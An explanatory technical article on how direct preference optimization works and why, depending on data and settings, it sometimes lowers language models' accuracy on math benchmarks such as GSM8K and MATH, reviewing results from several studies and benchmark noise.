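# Why standard direct preference optimization can lower reasoning accuracy

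## What does direct preference optimization change in a language model?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or an automatic check has marked one answer as better. Training widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the better and worse answers, relative to the same gap under a frozen reference model, which is usually a copy of the model from before training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers were then using to turn raw language models into chat assistants.

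Direct preference optimization (DPO) worked well for chat, but its record is more mixed on problems that have a right answer. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) noted in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* that DPO-style methods for general instruction following made only moderate gains on standard reasoning tasks, or even lowered scores. When they trained a model with plain DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to competition mathematics problems, it did not improve. This seems odd, since a model that learns to favour correct solutions over incorrect ones ought to solve more problems. The explanation starts with the quantities that the training changes.

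### The probability of a whole solution

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The product becomes very small for long responses. If the model gives each token in a 200-token solution a probability of 0.9, the whole solution has a probability of about seven in ten billion. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Each token in the example contributes about −0.105, and the total is −21.1. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and a value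 closer to zero means a more likely response. A change in one token's log-probability changes the total by the same amount. If one token's probability drops from 0.9 to 0.1 and the others don't change, the solution's log-probability falls by 2.2 and the solution becomes nine times less likely.

Before any preference training, the probability a model gives a solution is a poor guide to whether the solution is right. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many solutions per problem from PaLM-540B, a large Google model, and compared their probabilities after adjusting for length. The probabilities were close together and did not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones well.

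The older way to change the probabilities is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A developer collects good responses and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of each one. The loss is the negative log-probability of the given tokens, as in pre-training. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 models this way on written solutions to school mathematics problems.

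Because SFT uses no bad responses, it can make them more likely along with the good ones. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on correct solutions, the log-probabilities of incorrect solutions to the same problems also rose and stayed close to those of the correct ones. The obvious remedy seems to be a method that also lowers the probability of incorrect solutions.

### From comparisons to a loss

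RLHF usually has three stages. Developers first apply SFT. They then sample two responses to each prompt, ask people which is better, and train a separate network, the reward model, to predict their choices. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximize the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The process requires several networks and repeated sampling of new text during training.

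Rafailov and colleagues used algebra to remove the reward model. In the known solution to the penalised problem, the best possible model $\pi^*$ gives each response its probability under the reference model, scaled up or down according to the reward $r$.

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes the probabilities add up to one and is far too expensive to calculate. Solving the equation for the reward gives

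$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, under which the chance that a person prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction cancels it. Only the probabilities that two language models give to two responses remain. Rafailov and colleagues then put the model in training in the place of $\pi^*$ and fitted it to the recorded choices. For one pair, the loss is

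$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta m),\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

and the loss for a dataset is the average over its pairs. The symbols are these:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected response (the letters stand for "winner" and "loser").
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, whose parameters never change.
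- $m$ is the margin: the chosen response's change in log-probability relative to the reference model, minus the rejected response's change.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is the constant from the drift penalty. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

The model in training usually starts out identical to its reference. Both ratios then equal 1, so their logarithms and the margin are zero. Since $\sigma(0)$ is one half, the loss starts at $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$ for every pair of responses.

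The constant $\beta$ determines how large a margin the model needs to lower the loss by a given amount. Reducing the loss to 0.313 takes a margin of 10 when $\beta=0.1$, but only 2 when $\beta=0.5$. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from its starting point.

### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss shows which way each step moves the parameters. For one pair it is

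$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\Big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell_w-\nabla_\theta\,\ell_l\Big)$$

Here $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the model in training. Each training step subtracts the gradient, which cancels the minus sign in front. The first term in the large brackets therefore pushes the probability of the chosen response up, and the second pushes the probability of the rejected response down. SFT on the chosen response would apply only the upward push.

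The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ weights both pushes equally. It starts at 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, it falls to 0.27 when the margin reaches 10 and rises to 0.73 when the margin reaches −10, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. The weight approaches zero as the margin grows but never reaches it, so widening the margin always lowers the loss a little further.

Rafailov and colleagues considered this weighting essential. They also tried unlikelihood training, an older method that raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without the weighting. When summarising Reddit posts, a model trained this way repeated the word "when" dozens of times in a row. They attributed this to lowering the rejected response's log-probability without constraint.

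The two responses enter the loss only through the margin. The table below takes $\beta=0.1$ and gives three very different outcomes for one pair.

| Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +5 | −5 | 10 | 0.313 |
| +20 | +10 | 10 | 0.313 |
| −10 | −20 | 10 | 0.313 |

In the last row, the chosen response has become about 22,000 times less likely, yet the loss is the same as in the row where that response became more likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, describe this as under-specification, because the loss specifies how the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities should change but not how each one should change. The chosen response can therefore lose probability while the loss improves, which researchers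 call likelihood displacement.

How much a fall in the preferred response's probability matters depends on the data. Yuan and colleagues point out that in the original RLHF procedure, both responses came from a model still in training, so it was unclear whether the preferred one should become more likely. There is much less doubt that the probability of a correct solution to a mathematics problem should rise, or at least hold steady.

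### From chat to reasoning

Chat suited DPO as a first use because a request for advice or a summary has no single right answer that a program could check, and people find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an expert response. Public collections of such comparisons already existed, including 170,000 dialogues from the AI company Anthropic. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters: writing film reviews with a positive tone, summarizing Reddit posts, and single-turn dialogue. None of these tasks tested mathematics or logic. GPT-4, used as the judge, rated the DPO model's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

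Convenience was also part of DPO's appeal. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as aligning models in a way similar to supervised learning, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that it is much simpler to implement and more stable to train than RLHF.

Work on reasoning had taken a different approach because solutions were easy to check by comparing their final answers with the known ones. Several groups had filtered a model's own solutions this way and repeated SFT on those with correct final answers. Most of the problems came from two benchmarks. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues built, contains 8,500 grade-school word problems (7,500 for training, 1,000 for testing) that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced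 MATH, which contains 12,500 high-school competition problems (7,500 for training, 5,000 for testing), each with a worked solution and a final answer in a marked box that a program can read.

The same check can produce preference data. In a correctness pair, the chosen response reaches the right final answer and the rejected response does not. To build such pairs, Pang and colleagues sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem from Llama-2-70B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, and sorted them into correct and incorrect sets by their final answers. They added the human-written solution to the correct set so that it was never empty, and dropped problems on which the model had made no mistake. They drew 10 pairs from each remaining problem, for a total of 55,000 to 60,000.

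This procedure needs no human judges, which makes it cheap, but its labels are crude. Cobbe and colleagues warned that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. A rejected solution may also be sound until one mistake near the end. Standard DPO doesn't account for either case because it adjusts the log-probability of the entire response, without separating good steps from bad ones.

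### Measuring accuracy

Studies of DPO on reasoning report accuracy in three main ways. The most common is greedy accuracy, the share of final answers that are correct when the model writes one solution per problem and always picks the most probable next token. Because this score depends on which token ranks first at each position, a particular correct solution can lose a good deal of log-probability without changing the greedy answer. The model may also reach the right answer through a solution that isn't in the training pairs.

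Majority voting, which Wang and colleagues introduced as self-consistency, samples many solutions and takes the most frequent final answer. With 40 samples, it raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Pang and colleagues measured a similar gain for Llama-2-70B-Chat before any preference training, from 55.6% with greedy decoding to 70.7% with a vote over 32 samples. Voting can easily change a score more than a training method does, so only scores obtained the same way are comparable.

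The third measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ sampled solutions is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing a larger number $n$ of samples per problem, counting the correct ones, $c$, and calculating

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the chance that a random subset of $k$ samples contains no correct one. With 2 correct solutions among 10, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 0.78. The measure is equivalent to letting an all-knowing judge pick the best of $k$ attempts, so it shows what a model can produce at all rather than what it usually produces.

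Training can move these measures in opposite directions. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 100 passes through the data. Its accuracy with one guess rose almost throughout, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply. They attributed the fall to overconfidence, meaning that the model had concentrated its probability on too few kinds of solution.

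## How much accuracy is lost when training on correct and incorrect solutions?

Researchers who write that DPO degrades reasoning can mean that the trained model solves fewer problems than it did before training, than it would have after SFT on the same correct solutions, or than it would have after training on the same pairs with another preference loss. Suppose a model solves 50% of a test before training, 52% after DPO, 54% after SFT on the correct solutions, and 56% after training with another preference loss. DPO improved this model, but less than the other two methods did.

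Only a score below the starting model's shows that training lowered accuracy. Comparing DPO with SFT tests whether including the rejected solutions helped. Comparing it with another loss is useful for choosing a method, but gives only weak evidence that DPO lowered accuracy. In *GPO* (2025), a study of training that concentrates on the critical steps of a solution, standard DPO scored 1.05 to 6.67 points lower than the step-focused version of DPO on all seven reported measures. Standard DPO could still have improved on the starting model on all seven.

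### The largest reported losses

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, measured very large drops in accuracy from the starting model. Their method weights each step of a solution by a score from a separate network trained to estimate whether the reasoning is on track. Standard DPO was one of the baselines. They started from four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that had already been through SFT on mathematics solutions.

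For each training problem, they sampled 32 solutions and kept the four correct ones with the highest average step scores and the four incorrect ones with the lowest. They paired each correct solution with each incorrect one, giving 16 correctness pairs. They trained for one pass through the pairs, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and $\beta=0.05$. They give these settings for preference training in general, so the DPO baseline presumably shared them. The table shows greedy accuracy in percent.

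| Starting model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after DPO | Change | MATH before | MATH after DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7 | 70.7 | −7.0 | 28.2 | 24.8 | −3.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 78.5 | 62.3 | −16.2 | 32.6 | 23.4 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 86.4 | 87.3 | +0.9 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 88.3 | 27.3 | −61.0 | 53.9 | 20.0 | −33.9 |

Xu and colleagues report the last MATH change as −23.9, but subtracting their scores gives −33.9. Three of the four models got worse on both benchmarks. The other gained 0.9 points on GSM8K, or about 12 of the 1,319 test problems.

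The pattern was similar on two harder tests that did not resemble the training problems. One consists of 385 problems from China's 2023 university entrance examination, translated into English, and the other of 272 undergraduate science problems. Llama-3-8B-SFT's accuracy fell from 20.5% to 11.7% on the examination problems and from 12.5% to 9.9% on the undergraduate ones. Qwen2-7B-SFT's fell from 33.0% to 8.8% on the examination problems and from 15.8% to 8.1% on the undergraduate ones. MetaMath-Mistral-7B's accuracy stayed about the same on the examination problems and fell by 3.0 points on the undergraduate ones. DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT solved about three more problems on one test and about two fewer on the other.

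### Did the Qwen2 run fail?

Across the four models, DPO lowered accuracy by an average of 20.8 points on GSM8K and 11.6 on MATH. Qwen2's much larger losses skew these averages. Without it, the average losses are 7.4 and 4.2 points.

A fall in accuracy from 88% to 27% on grade-school problems may be due to something other than a loss of reasoning ability. A model also gets no credit if it repeats itself, stops early or puts its answer outside the part of the output that is checked, and accuracy alone can't distinguish these failures from bad reasoning.

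Faulty scoring is an unlikely explanation, though, and any fault was more likely in the DPO training. Xu and colleagues also scored two publicly released models from *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024), which proposed training a model to prefer a correct next step to the first wrong one, given the correct steps before it. Xu and colleagues found that this method added 1.0 point on MATH for Qwen2-7B-SFT and 1.2 for DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT, exactly the gains that *Step-DPO* had reported.

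The starting model doesn't seem to be the cause of the loss either. Lai and colleagues had trained the same Qwen2-7B-SFT with standard DPO as a baseline, using 5,000 training examples, and its MATH accuracy rose from 54.8% to 55.0%, or ten more of the 5,000 test problems. A 72-billion-parameter model from the same family rose from 61.7% to 62.5%. Step-level training did better, at 55.8% and 64.1%, but both models still scored slightly higher after standard DPO than before it.

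In that study, the DPO model's margin on validation pairs levelled off at a small value. Lai and colleagues concluded that the model couldn't locate the errors in wrong solutions, because the first error often comes midway through an otherwise correct answer. The small margin also suggests that DPO had changed the model little, which would explain why accuracy barely changed.

Xu and colleagues' settings allowed the model to change much more. At $\beta=0.05$, reaching a given loss takes a margin eight times as large as at $\beta=0.4$, the value Lai and colleagues used for their step-level training of 7B models. Xu and colleagues also paired each of four correct solutions with each of four incorrect ones, so a single pass through the data pushes each wrong solution down four times. The problems came from Lai and colleagues' collection of about 10,000 examples, which would yield up to 160,000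 pairs if every example supplied a usable problem.

The Qwen2 figure is therefore better evidence that a DPO run can fail badly than of how much accuracy DPO usually loses. A developer who saw GSM8K accuracy fall to 27% would change the settings and try again. But discarding the whole experiment would understate the harm DPO can do. Llama-3-8B-SFT lost 16.2 points and MetaMath-Mistral-7B lost 7.0, though both models could still solve most GSM8K problems. Qwen2's collapse may be a more extreme case of whatever happened to them.

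Xu and colleagues were proposing a competitor to DPO, so they had more reason to tune their own method than the baseline. Even if nobody meant to handicap DPO, settings that suit a step-weighted loss may not suit the standard one. This makes the size of the reported accuracy drops less certain, but an incentive to favor a new method doesn't necessarily produce a drop in the baseline. Lai and colleagues were also proposing a competitor, and their DPO baseline improved slightly.

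### The same starting model with other settings

A second team with a competing method obtained clear gains from DPO. In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) generated solutions whose errors begin at a chosen step, and compared training on these with standard DPO. One of their starting models was MetaMath-Mistral-7B, which had the same initial scores as in Xu and colleagues' study.

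| | Xu and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 2 |
| Pairs per problem | 16 | about 1 |
| GSM8K before and after DPO | 77.7 → 70.7 | 77.7 → 81.0 |
| MATH before and after DPO | 28.2 → 24.8 | 28.2 → 28.7 |

The two DPO models differed by 10.3 points on GSM8K. Lu and colleagues used a $\beta$ ten times larger, a fifth of the learning rate and about 13,000 pairs. Each of these changes should keep the model closer to its starting point, but they were made together, so we can't tell from this comparison which one mattered most.

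The two groups also chose their pairs differently. Lu and colleagues sampled solutions to each problem until they had one correct and one incorrect, and discarded correct solutions in which the model flagged an error or apologised for one. They then checked by hand 87 of the solutions with correct final answers and found mistakes in only 2 of 369 steps. Xu and colleagues used the correct solutions that the scoring network rated highest and the incorrect ones it rated lowest.

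DPO also improved the other three models in Lu and colleagues' study:

- A Mistral-7B model that Lu and colleagues had fine-tuned on solutions mixing text with program code went from 76.8% to 78.8% on GSM8K and from 43.2% to 45.1% on MATH.
- MathCoder-Mistral-7B, which they fine-tuned on a public collection of solutions, went from 78.1% to 79.2% and from 39.3% to 42.9%.
- A model with 20 billion parameters, based on InternLM2, went from 86.4% to 87.0% and from 55.8% to 57.6%. It also gained between 1.2 and 1.6 points on each of three Chinese mathematics tests.

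Lu and colleagues repeated each experiment with more than twice as many standard pairs, to match the amount their own method used, but the extra data didn't always help. MetaMath-Mistral-7B improved a little further, to 81.4% and 29.0%. MathCoder-Mistral-7B did worse than it had with fewer pairs, at 78.3% and 41.1%, although it stayed above its starting scores. Lu and colleagues' step-controlled method beat standard DPO on every model, so here too DPO improved on the starting model, but by less than another method did.

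Lin (2025), in *MDPO*, tested standard DPO as a baseline on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model already trained to follow instructions, and found almost no effect on accuracy. GSM8K accuracy went from 81.7% to 81.9% and MATH accuracy from 54.2% to 54.6%. SimPO, a preference loss that uses no reference model, reached 82.1% and 54.9%. MDPO, which combines comparisons of whole solutions with comparisons of later reasoning and single calculations, reached 83.4% and 56.5%.

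Changes of a few tenths of a point are best treated as no change, because MATH scores for the same released model differ by more than that between studies. Lai and colleagues measured DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT at 52.9%, while Xu and colleagues measured it at 51.7%. The gap is wider for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which Lai and colleagues report at 49.6% and Lin reports at 54.2%. Comparing two models within one study removes much of this variation, but a gain of 0.2 points on GSM8K is still only about three problems.

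### Comparing DPO with KTO and NCA

Evidence against DPO also comes from researchers who weren't proposing a replacement for it. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024), Yuan, Cui and colleagues built a family of reasoning models called Eurus and a large dataset to train them. They tried DPO and two existing alternatives, and described the harm from DPO as surprising.

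The alternatives were KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which treats each response as desirable or undesirable without needing a pair, and NCA (noise contrastive alignment). Unlike DPO, both account for how far each response's probability has moved from its value under the reference model. The starting model was Mistral-7B after SFT on correct solutions and general instructions. It was trained for one pass through the data with $\beta=0.1$ and the same learning rate that Xu and colleagues later used. The table gives accuracy on single-turn problems, in percent.

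| Test | Before | DPO | KTO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Plus (altered GSM8K problems) | 52.1 | 51.0 | 55.0 | 54.9 |
| MATH | 32.6 | 28.3 | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| TheoremQA (university-level science) | 20.0 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 20.9 |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 82.2 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| ASDiv (short word problems) | 84.1 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 85.4 |
| Mean of these five | 54.2 | 52.5 | 55.6 | 56.0 |
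| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 64.6 | 65.0 | 67.6 | 64.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 55.5 | 50.6 | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| LeetCode (competition programming) | 20.0 | 8.3 | 18.9 | 14.4 |

DPO lowered the model's average accuracy across the study's 12 tests from 46.5% to 44.5%, while KTO raised it to 48.8% and NCA to 48.1%. DPO lowered eight scores and raised four. Its largest loss was on LeetCode, where KTO and NCA also lowered accuracy. Its largest gains were on problems that allow several rounds of feedback, where KTO and NCA also raised accuracy. Yuan, Cui and colleagues attribute part of these gains to the new data, because SFT had used no multi-turn solutions.

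They also tried DPO on a model with 70 billion parameters, and the run failed. The implicit reward of a response in DPO is $\beta$ times its change in log-probability. In this run the rewards fell towards minus infinity, which means the model was giving the responses almost no probability. KTO and NCA trained the same model without trouble, and raised its average from 57.1% to 58.4% with KTO and 59.0% with NCA. Xu and colleagues' DPO run on Qwen2 also ended very badly on reasoning data.

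In the 7B experiment, the reward of the chosen responses fell below zero under DPO but rose under KTO and NCA. Yuan, Cui and colleagues suspected that this explained the difference in accuracy. They argued that an open-ended request has many acceptable answers, while a reasoning problem has few correct solutions among many wrong ones, so lowering the reward of correct solutions should do more harm in reasoning. KTO had the highest final reward and the highest overall average, followed by NCA and then DPO. The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on three training runs, and NCA did slightly better than KTO on the five mathematics tests alone.

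The training data limits what the Eurus results can show about correctness pairs. Only 220,000 of the 560,000 pairs compared correct and incorrect solutions, and the other 340,000 were general chat comparisons from UltraFeedback. The starting model also didn't write the solutions in the reasoning pairs. The correct ones came mostly from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and the incorrect ones from several open models. KTO and NCA used the same mixture, so the mixture alone can't explain why DPO did worse, but it might explain part of the fall below the starting model.

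### The missing comparison with supervised fine-tuning

The main comparisons in these studies don't include a model trained with SFT on the chosen responses alone. Without that control, it is hard to tell whether a gain from DPO came from comparing correct solutions with incorrect ones or from more training on correct ones. Pang and colleagues did train such a model, in the experiments that also tested a loss meant to keep the correct solution's probability from falling.

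Lu and colleagues' 3.3-point gain on GSM8K might have been larger if they had trained on only the 13,000 correct solutions. But MetaMath-Mistral-7B had already been through SFT on 395,000 solutions, so it might have gained nothing from another 13,000. Lin's near-zero result is ambiguous in the same way. DPO did no visible harm to Qwen2-7B-Instruct, but SFT might have improved it.

### Differences between base models

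In these studies, training with the standard DPO loss changed GSM8K accuracy by between −61.0 and +3.3 points, so the loss does not always lower accuracy. The change depends on the model, the preference pairs and the settings. Results for the two models that appear in more than one study suggest that the training recipe matters at least as much as the choice of model. For example, Qwen2-7B-SFT scored 55.0% on MATH after standard DPO in one study and 20.0% in another.

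Even so, the recipe can't explain differences within Xu and colleagues' experiment if all four baselines shared it. One proposed explanation is the quality of the earlier supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) connects DPO's sensitivity to SFT quality with the way DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones. On this account, a model needs to produce good solutions reliably before DPO starts, because DPO will do little to teach it to.

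DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT and Qwen2-7B-SFT do not easily fit a simple version of this explanation. Lai and colleagues had fine-tuned both on the same 299,000 solutions, so the quality of the SFT data was the same, and the two models started within two points of each other on GSM8K. DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT then gained 0.9 points, while Qwen2-7B-SFT lost 61.0 despite its high starting score, which evidently gave no protection. A DeepSeekMath model had written the solutions, so they were probably closer to what the DeepSeekMath base model would have written. That might have made its fine-tuning more stable, but one run per model is not enough to distinguish such an effect from chance.

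These results come from models released in 2023 (Mistral-7B) and 2024 (Llama 3, DeepSeekMath and Qwen2). Lin was still using Qwen2 and Llama 3 in 2025. Some of the models solved fewer than a third of MATH problems before DPO, so there is little reason to expect losses of the same size in later models with much more mathematical training. To find out how much accuracy a current model loses, a developer would have to compare the DPO-trained model with both its starting checkpoint and an SFT run on the same chosen solutions.

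## Does preference training on general chat data lower math and logic scores?

Many developers use DPO to make a chat assistant more helpful, without meaning to change its mathematical ability. In their training pairs, the chosen response may just be clearer or more complete than the rejected one. If the model's mathematics score then falls, that is a side effect, and its cause may differ from what made models worse after training on correctness pairs. As with Qwen2-7B-SFT's collapse, it's unclear from the score alone whether the model reasons worse or only presents its answers badly.

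### Nine preference losses on the same chat prompts

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, trained four models with DPO and eight other preference losses. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of general requests, each with four responses from different models. Two of the starting models, labelled Base, had been trained with SFT on public chat conversations. The other two were instruction-tuned models that Mistral and Meta had released. For these two, Meng and colleagues sampled five new responses per prompt from the model itself, scored them with a reward model, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

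They then tested the models on GSM8K, with five worked examples in each prompt. The first row of the table gives the percentage accuracy before preference training, and the other rows give the change afterwards in percentage points.

| | Mistral-Base (7B) | Mistral-Instruct (7B) | Llama-3-Base (8B) | Llama-3-Instruct (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | −6.4 | −0.2 | −7.7 | −18.9 |
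| R-DPO | −10.0 | −3.5 | −7.1 | −24.8 |
| SimPO | −5.9 | −5.2 | −14.8 | −18.0 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −1.1 | −23.7 | −10.5 |
| KTO | +10.4 | −1.7 | −7.4 | −11.7 |
| RRHF | −23.4 | −2.7 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| SLiC-HF | +5.6 | −0.8 | +2.5 | −2.1 |
| CPO | +4.9 | −1.8 | +0.6 | −1.3 |
| ORPO | +14.0 | −3.6 | +3.7 | −4.1 |

DPO lowered the score of all four models, although Mistral-Instruct solved only two fewer problems. Other methods lowered scores too. Accuracy fell in 29 of the 36 runs, including every run that started from an instruction-tuned model. RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO all contain an SFT term on the chosen response. Apart from RRHF's collapse on Mistral-Base, none of them lowered a model's score by more than 4.1 points.

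The same training made the models better at chat. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with its own, Llama-3-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate rose from 26.0% to 40.3% after DPO. Its scores on multiple-choice tests also held up. Its score on MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, barely changed, and its score on ARC, a set of science questions, rose by 3.0 points. GSM8K was the only one of the six benchmarks in this group that required a written solution, so the training may have harmed mathematics in particular or written solutions in general.

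Better preference labels reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. When Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama-3-Instruct responses with a stronger reward model, DPO still lowered GSM8K accuracy from 68.7% to 54.5%. But when they applied the same recipe to Google's Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K accuracy rose from 87.4% to 88.5%, on a version of the test without worked examples, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 51.1% to 67.8%. They suspected an underlying difference between the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models but did not identify it.

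The table covers only models from 2023 and 2024. Even among these, the Gemma result shows that preference training on chat data does not necessarily lower math scores.

### A pipeline in which mathematics improved

Later in 2024, the Allen Institute for AI published a complete recipe for turning Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports scores after each stage, so readers can isolate the effect of preference training. The table gives scores, in percent, after SFT and then after preference training.

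| Model size | GSM8K | MATH | BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 76.2 → 84.3 | 31.5 → 42.0 | 69.7 → 68.7 |
| 70B | 91.1 → 93.5 | 53.7 → 62.3 | 82.6 → 84.8 |
| 405B | 93.6 → 94.2 | 63.4 → 59.9 | 88.0 → 88.8 |

Math scores improved in five of the six comparisons, and by more than 8 points in three of them. In the sixth, the largest model's MATH score fell by 3.5 points. A final stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then raised that score to 67.3%.

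Lambert and colleagues did not use standard DPO, however. They divided each response's change in log-probability by its length in tokens, so the margin became

$$m_{\text{norm}}=\frac{\Delta_w}{|y_w|}-\frac{\Delta_l}{|y_l|}$$

where $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the changes for the chosen and rejected responses, and $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are their lengths. Under the standard loss, a long response can contribute more to the margin simply because it has more tokens whose probabilities can change.

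About 35,000 of the roughly 425,000 prompts they list for the preference stage also came from mathematics collections rather than chat. GPT-4o rated the responses for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, without an answer key. But a judge that rates truthfulness will often prefer a correct solution to a wrong one, and the pool of models that wrote the responses included strong proprietary ones. Some pairs therefore probably set a preferred correct solution against a rejected wrong one.

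*Tülu 3* is good evidence that a broad preference stage can accompany large gains in math. But its training included math prompts, and we can't tell what would have happened without them. Adding math prompts may be a reasonable first step for a developer who wants to protect math scores while training on chat data, but the published scores don't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the changed loss.

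### When is a drop larger than noise?

A more recent result is much smaller. *RoadMapper* (2026) describes a system that uses several language models to write research plans. One of them, Qwen3-32B, grades the plans, and the system's developers used DPO to bring its grades closer to those of human experts. They used 818 pairs of written evaluations, 36 of which taught only the correct output format. These pairs are narrower than general chat data, but the preference they express is also unrelated to solving math problems.

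The developers checked whether the preference training had harmed the model's other abilities. Accuracy fell from 79.83% to 78.11% on GSM8K and from 88.40% to 87.80% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. But the model improved by 2.34 points on simple programming tasks and by 2.00 points on the reasoning part of LiveBench, a regularly updated test.

Benchmark scores would vary somewhat even if training had changed nothing, because any set of test problems is only a sample of the problems that could have been on the test. If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ problems, the standard error of its score is

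$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The starting model's score has a standard error of 1.4 points on the 500 MATH problems and 1.1 points on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. A difference between two scores is noisier than either score alone. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points on MATH-500 and 1.6 on GSM8K. The MATH-500 drop, which amounts to three problems, is 0.3 standard errors, and the GSM8K drop is 1.1 standard errors. Both are smaller than the roughly two standard errors researchers usually look for before they treat a difference as more than chance.

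*RoadMapper* gives the size of GSM8K as 8,792 problems, which counts the training and test sets together. A score of 78.11% is possible in a single run on all 8,792 problems but not on the 1,319 test problems alone, where 1,030 correct answers give 78.09% and 1,031 give 78.17%. If the developers used the full set, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.6 points and the drop becomes 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance.

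Both versions of the model answered the same problems, so their scores are not independent. A better test counts the problems that exactly one version solved. Suppose the model had a net loss of 23 problems out of 1,319, which is about the size of the reported drop. That loss would be 3.0 standard errors if their results differed on 60 problems, but only 1.3 if they differed on 300. This calculation requires the results for individual problems, which can't be recovered from the two percentages.

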